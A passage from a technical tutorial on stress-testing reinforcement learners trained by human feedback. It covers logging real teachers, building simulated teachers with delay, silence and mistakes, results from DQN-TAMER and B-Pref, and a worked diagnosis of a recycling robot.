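| 59 | 95% | up to 5% |

The last column uses the same 95 per cent standard. By that standard, a failure that occurs in 1 per cent of runs would take 299 runs to detect. Each run has to start with a new learner and new random numbers, so 59 episodes from one learner count as one run.

### Logging a real teacher

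The procedure starts with a few sessions in which a person teaches the learner. At every step, the program records the time, the state, the action, any press, and whether the teacher was watching. This log provides four properties of the teacher.

**Rate** is the number of presses per watched step. The designer should compute it separately for good and bad moves, and for early and late training. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) adds time spent per request as a measure of feedback volume, because a count alone is a poor measure of effort. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, suggest tracking how response times change over a session as a rough sign of mental load. If presses get slower as well as rarer, tiredness is a more likely explanation than satisfaction.

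Delay is easiest to measure by staging a few events that nobody could misjudge. The program should keep every measured delay, because an average hides the slow ones.

**Sign balance** is the share of presses that are praise. The designer should also add up the teacher's signals along every short route that returns to its starting point, because the total for one of these loops can be positive even when praise and criticism balance overall.

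**Self-agreement** comes from asking about the same recorded move twice, some time apart. If each answer is wrong with probability ε, independently of the other, two answers agree with probability A = (1 − ε)² + ε². Solving for ε gives

ε = (1 − √(2A − 1))/2

Suppose a teacher gives the same answer both times on 41 of 50 repeated clips. The agreement rate A is then 0.82, and the estimated error rate ε is 0.1. With only 50 repeats, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 17 per cent, so the learner has to work across that range. The designer also needs some clips whose right answer is known, because repeats can't reveal a bias.

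Repeating questions can help to distinguish a teacher's occasional mistakes from changes in their standards. *Pref-GUIDE* found that people judged near-identical behaviour differently, but did not separate these two causes. If the teacher's answers to the same questions agree within the first week and within the third week but differ between those weeks, the teacher's standards have probably changed.

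### Building the simulated teacher

With these measurements, a program can imitate the person. After each of the learner's moves, it does four things:

1. It judges the move as this person usually did in that situation.
2. It reverses the judgment with probability ε.
3. It stays silent as often as the person did after such moves at that stage of training.
4. It draws a delay from the logged list and delivers the press when the delay has passed.

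The designer leaves one session out when fitting the simulated teacher, then checks whether the teacher reproduces the rate, delay, balance and agreement of that session's feedback. The designer then tests the learner with no faults, with each fault alone, and finally with several together.

*DQN-TAMER* is a good model of this stage, although its researchers chose the faults by hand instead of fitting them to a log. In 2018 they compared four learners. DQN (deep Q-network), a neural-network version of Q-learning, learned from a programmed task reward alone. A second version added each press to that reward on the step when the press arrived. Deep TAMER learned only from the teacher. The new method, DQN-TAMER, trained both kinds of network separately and took the action with the highest

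α_q Q(s,a) + α_h H(s,a)

where Q estimates the return from the task reward and H predicts the teacher's feedback. Both weights started at 1. The program multiplied α_h by 0.9999 at every step, which halves it about every 6,900 steps, so the task reward gradually took over. The teacher's presses never entered Q, so bootstrapping could not spread them.

The simulated teacher had up to four limitations:

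| Limitation | How the researchers simulated it |
|---|---|
| Coarse feedback | Every press was +1 or −1 |
| Late feedback | A press came 0, 1 or 2 steps late, with probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 |
| Dropped feedback | The teacher responded with a set probability, either high or low |
| A teacher who leaves | All feedback stopped after 30 episodes |

The two TAMER learners did not know the true delays and assumed that 0, 1 and 2 steps were equally likely.

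One task was an 8 × 8 maze with the goal five squares from the start and a limit of 1,000 steps. The task reward was −0.01 per step and +1 at the goal. In one version the learner was given its coordinates, and in a harder one it was given only the eight squares around it. The other task was a 5 × 5 taxi game in which the learner had to collect a passenger and drop them at the right place, for a reward of 20. The teacher praised moves that reduced the number of squares to the current target and punished the rest. Each result was a trimmed mean of 30 runs, three from each of ten starting conditions.

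In the maze, the researchers tested both response rates with and without delay. With prompt feedback, the learner that added presses to its task reward beat plain DQN, which had no teacher. With late feedback, it did only about as well as plain DQN. This result is milder than the paper's claim that ignoring the delay can make the effect of feedback entirely negative.

Rarer feedback slowed every learner that used it. Deep TAMER did particularly badly, and DQN-TAMER did best. When feedback stopped after 30 episodes, DQN-TAMER outperformed the others in both versions of the maze and in the taxi game. Deep TAMER seemed to stall because it had nothing else to learn from, while DQN-TAMER kept improving from the task reward.

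The researchers also trained a small car robot in a physical maze, using a person's facial expressions as feedback. A happy expression counted as +1, and expressions such as anger or fear counted as −1. The classifier that read the expressions reversed the sign about 15 per cent of the time, but the robot still learned the maze. Unlike the simulations, this demonstration did not include repeated runs.

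The simulation was a fairly gentle stress test. The true delay averaged 0.8 steps and the assumed delay averaged 1, so the wrong assumption was nearly right. Every step closer earned +1 and every step back earned −1, so the simulated teacher could not create a loop with a positive total reward, whereas 36 of the 39 real teachers in Ho and colleagues' study left such a loop. A trimmed mean also hides rare failures, because it discards the worst runs along with the best.

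Tests also have to combine faults, because their effects don't simply add up. Cruz and colleagues varied the frequency and quality of advice, along with how often the learner obeyed it. Learners that followed only a quarter of the advice did much better than obedient ones when the advice was poor, and worse when it was good. Switching late feedback, silence, slips and moving standards on or off gives 16 combinations, which take 944 runs at 59 runs each. If that is too many, a designer can test only the clean teacher, each fault alone and all four together, which takes 354 runs.

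### Scripted teachers in B-Pref

Much research on learning from comparisons uses ready-made scripted teachers, which follow fixed rules and do not imitate any particular person. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) is a benchmark with six such teachers. Each compares two clips using the task's true reward, which is hidden from the learner.

| Teacher | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| Oracle | Always prefers the clip with more reward |
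| Stoc | Chooses at random by Christiano and colleagues' formula, so a clip whose total reward is higher by 1 wins 73% of the time |
| Mistake | Gives the wrong answer 10% of the time |
| Skip | Declines to answer when both clips are poor |
| Equal | Calls two clips equal when their rewards are close |
| Myopic | Gives each step 0.9 times the weight of the next, so the end of a clip counts most |

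For the myopic teacher, the first step of a 50-step clip has only 0.6 per cent of the weight of the last.

Lee and colleagues gave each teacher one fault at a time, and tested PEBBLE and a PPO-based learner on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks, with ten runs each. Both learners did fairly well when the answers were correct, but often did poorly with Stoc and Mistake, the two teachers that give wrong answers at random. On the four-legged robot, Skip and Equal were more useful than Oracle, so a teacher who doesn't choose between similar options can be better than one who always chooses. The main scores were interquartile means, which leave out the best and worst quarters of the results, though the supplement also gives ordinary means.

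Four years later, Luan and colleagues used the Oracle teacher for the main tests of STAIR, their method for choosing clips from the same stage of a task. RIME, one of the rival methods, had been designed for noisy answers, but they tested it with the error-free teacher too because imperfect feedback was outside the scope of their paper. The comparison can't show which method copes better with mistakes. They also ran each method only five times. With 500 comparisons, STAIR's success rate at opening a door averaged 52%, with a standard deviation of 23 percentage points.

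### What scripted teachers miss

B-Pref's simulated teachers judge recorded clips, so they have no reaction time to simulate. Their standards don't depend on how well the learner usually behaves. The Skip teacher gives no answer when behaviour is poor, while many real teachers stop giving feedback when it is good. Every scripted answer is computed from the task's reward, so the answers can't reflect preferences that the reward leaves out.

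Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, had eight people rate recorded robot behaviour on scales they chose themselves, with between 4 and 12 levels. People often gave different ratings to clips with similar task rewards, which the simulated raters never did.

Scripts can also get the timing wrong. Scripted supervisors for robot arms often step in when the current action is bad. In the 24 training runs that Teegavarapu and colleagues recorded, the quality of the current action was almost the same whether or not people stepped in. People reacted to a lack of progress over several steps. The researchers therefore wrote a supervisor that steps in with one probability if

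V(sₜ) − V(sₜ₋ₖ) < threshold

and with another probability otherwise. Here V is the value of a state according to a well-trained reference learner, and k is the number of steps the supervisor looks back.

They then compared this supervisor's ranking of six learning methods with the ranking from real people. The two matched exactly, which a random ordering has a 1 in 720 chance of doing. Supervisors that stepped in at random or reacted to single bad actions agreed less well with the human ranking. Comparing rankings is the right check for a simulated teacher used to help choose a learner, because that choice depends on the ranking rather than on every press.

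Replacing the script with a language model doesn't remove the problem. In a cooking simulator, *Interactive Visual Gym* (2026) found that simulated users reproduced much of people's behaviour but spoke to their assistant far more often, possibly because the program repeatedly asked whether they wanted to speak. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) predicted a person's judgments from examples of their other judgments. It scored 0.48 on harmlessness and 0.51 on helpfulness, compared with 0.45 and 0.50 for a model without the examples and 0.33 for random choice. A few examples from the log are therefore not enough to simulate a particular teacher.

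### Letting the simulated teacher fall silent

Once the learner succeeds reliably, the designer saves it and runs three identical copies. The first keeps learning while the teacher is silent, the second keeps learning while the teacher responds as before, and the third has learning turned off. If only the first copy's gaps on the probe states shrink, the teacher's silence is causing the shrinkage. If the third copy's behaviour also gets worse, the cause is its random exploration or a change to the task, because its estimates are fixed.

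For a learner with γ = 0 that records silence as 0, a formula predicts how long the good action stays ahead of a rival the learner doesn't try. The ranking reverses after more than

n = ln(Q_good / Q_rival) / ln(1/(1 − α))

silent visits. With estimates of 0.8 and 0.3 and α = 0.2, n is 4.4, so the fifth silent visit reverses it. If the estimates fall faster than this, something besides silence is lowering them. The simulated teacher should then come back, so that the designer can count how many presses it takes to repair the damage.

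### From symptom to cause

Several faults produce similar behavior in the learner, so many of the checks below use the saved log. Some only read the log, while others replay it by running the program again on the same steps with one setting changed.

| Symptom | Likely causes | Check that tells them apart |
|---|---|---|
| The learner circles while its reward rises | A positive circuit, or a way out that it has hardly tried | Lead it through the exit until the estimates there settle. If it still returns to the loop, the loop pays more |
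| It relapses after a perfect run | Extra praise that makes avoiding the goal pay, rising standards, or random exploration | Switch exploration off. If relapses continue, compare the teacher's signals for the same moves before and after the run |
| Its estimates decay during silence | Silence recorded as 0, or an average reward subtracted from each silent step | With γ = 0, see where positive estimates go. Recorded zeros pull them toward 0, and subtraction can push them below it |
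| Praise weakens the praised action | A press smaller than the model predicted, or credit sent to another action | Print the press, the old estimate and the error. A negative error means weak praise, and no update means misplaced credit |
| It swaps between two actions | Slips, silence, or teachers who want different things | Plot both estimates. Slips make them wobble around steady levels, and silence makes them sink together. Then split the log by teacher |
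| The action after the right one gets the credit | Late presses, or a teacher who really means the later action | Pause after each action in a few trials. If the credit moves back one action, the presses were late |

### One diagnosis, from log to fix

Suppose a robot sorts recycling, one bottle every ten seconds, and its owner wants it to rinse each bottle before binning it. The discount factor is 0, the step size is 0.2 and the program records silence as 0. After the first session, the estimate is 0.8 for rinsing and 0.3 for binning a bottle unrinsed, which the owner used to praise in the early days. In the second session, the robot starts to swap between the two:

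| Bottle | Action | Press | Q(rinse) | Q(bin) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | rinse | none | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| 3 | rinse | "good" | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| 4 to 7 | rinse | none | 0.250 | 0.300 |
| 8 | bin | none | 0.250 | 0.240 |
| 9 | rinse | none | 0.200 | 0.240 |
| 10 | bin | none | 0.200 | 0.192 |
| 11 | rinse | none | 0.160 | 0.192 |
| 12 | bin | "bad" | 0.160 | −0.046 |

Late presses can't explain this, because the owner reacts within a second and each bottle takes ten seconds. Conflicting feedback doesn't seem to explain it either, since there is only one teacher and neither press goes against rinsing. Both estimates fall from bottle 8 to bottle 11 without any press, which suggests that the lack of feedback is the cause.

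Two presses are too few to rule out a change of mind, so the designer shows the owner ten recorded clips of each action. The owner approves of rinsing every time and rejects nine of the ten unrinsed bottles. The robot's camera shows that the owner was in the room only for bottles 1 to 3 and bottle 12, so most of the zeros represent missing feedback.

The designer changes the program to skip silent steps and replays the log. The estimate for rinsing now rises to 0.84 at bottle 3 and stays there. But the replay is valid only up to bottle 7, because the repaired robot would have rinsed bottle 8, and the log doesn't show how the owner would have responded to that or to anything after it. From bottle 8 on, the test needs the simulated teacher.

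In simulation, mistaken presses can still reverse the ranking, though silence no longer can. Two mistaken "bad" presses in a row lower the estimate for rinsing from 0.84 to 0.47 and then to 0.18, below the 0.3 for binning. If the owner presses the wrong button 5 per cent of the time, both presses in any given pair will be wrong once in 400 pairs. With a smaller step size of 0.05, it would take seven mistakes in a row to reverse the ranking, but the owner would also need seven presses to stop the robot rinsing after a real change of mind. The designer has to choose between the two step sizes using the logged rate of mistaken presses and how often this owner changes their mind.

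### Finishing with live people

*Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024) surveyed 45 studies of learning from preferences, published from 2012 to 2024, and found that fewer than half had tested their method with anyone other than the researchers. Of the studies that recruited participants, only 41 per cent included non-experts.

Results from simulated teachers can also hold for human ones. In the same paper, 16 people trained learners on simulated balancing tasks with 40 or 48 comparisons, in sessions of about 1 to 1.5 hours per task. The paper's method beat PEBBLE with human teachers too, and on one of the two tasks it did about equally well with human and simulated teachers. Kharyal and colleagues also found only a small gap between learners trained on human ratings and on simulated ones. But people in both studies judged recorded behaviour, so the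 results are weak evidence about feedback given by pressing buttons while the learner is moving.

Live teachers can also respond to the improved learner in ways the log didn't record. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026), people answered fewer of an assistant's questions after it had been trained, an effect that the scripted model of their impatience was not designed to capture. The paper suggests that people stop once they think they have said enough. Similarly, a teacher whose feedback was logged with a clumsy robot may give feedback less often when the robot is good.

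The live test should therefore use people who didn't build the system, include some novices, and ask each person to leave for a while and come back. The program records the same measures as before and compares the new logs with the simulated teacher's. If eight people take part and no robot fails, the true failure rate could still be as high as 31 per cent, so the simulated runs remain the main evidence about rare failures. If a live teacher causes a failure that the simulation never produced, the designer can add that teacher's habits to the simulation and repeat the 59 runs.
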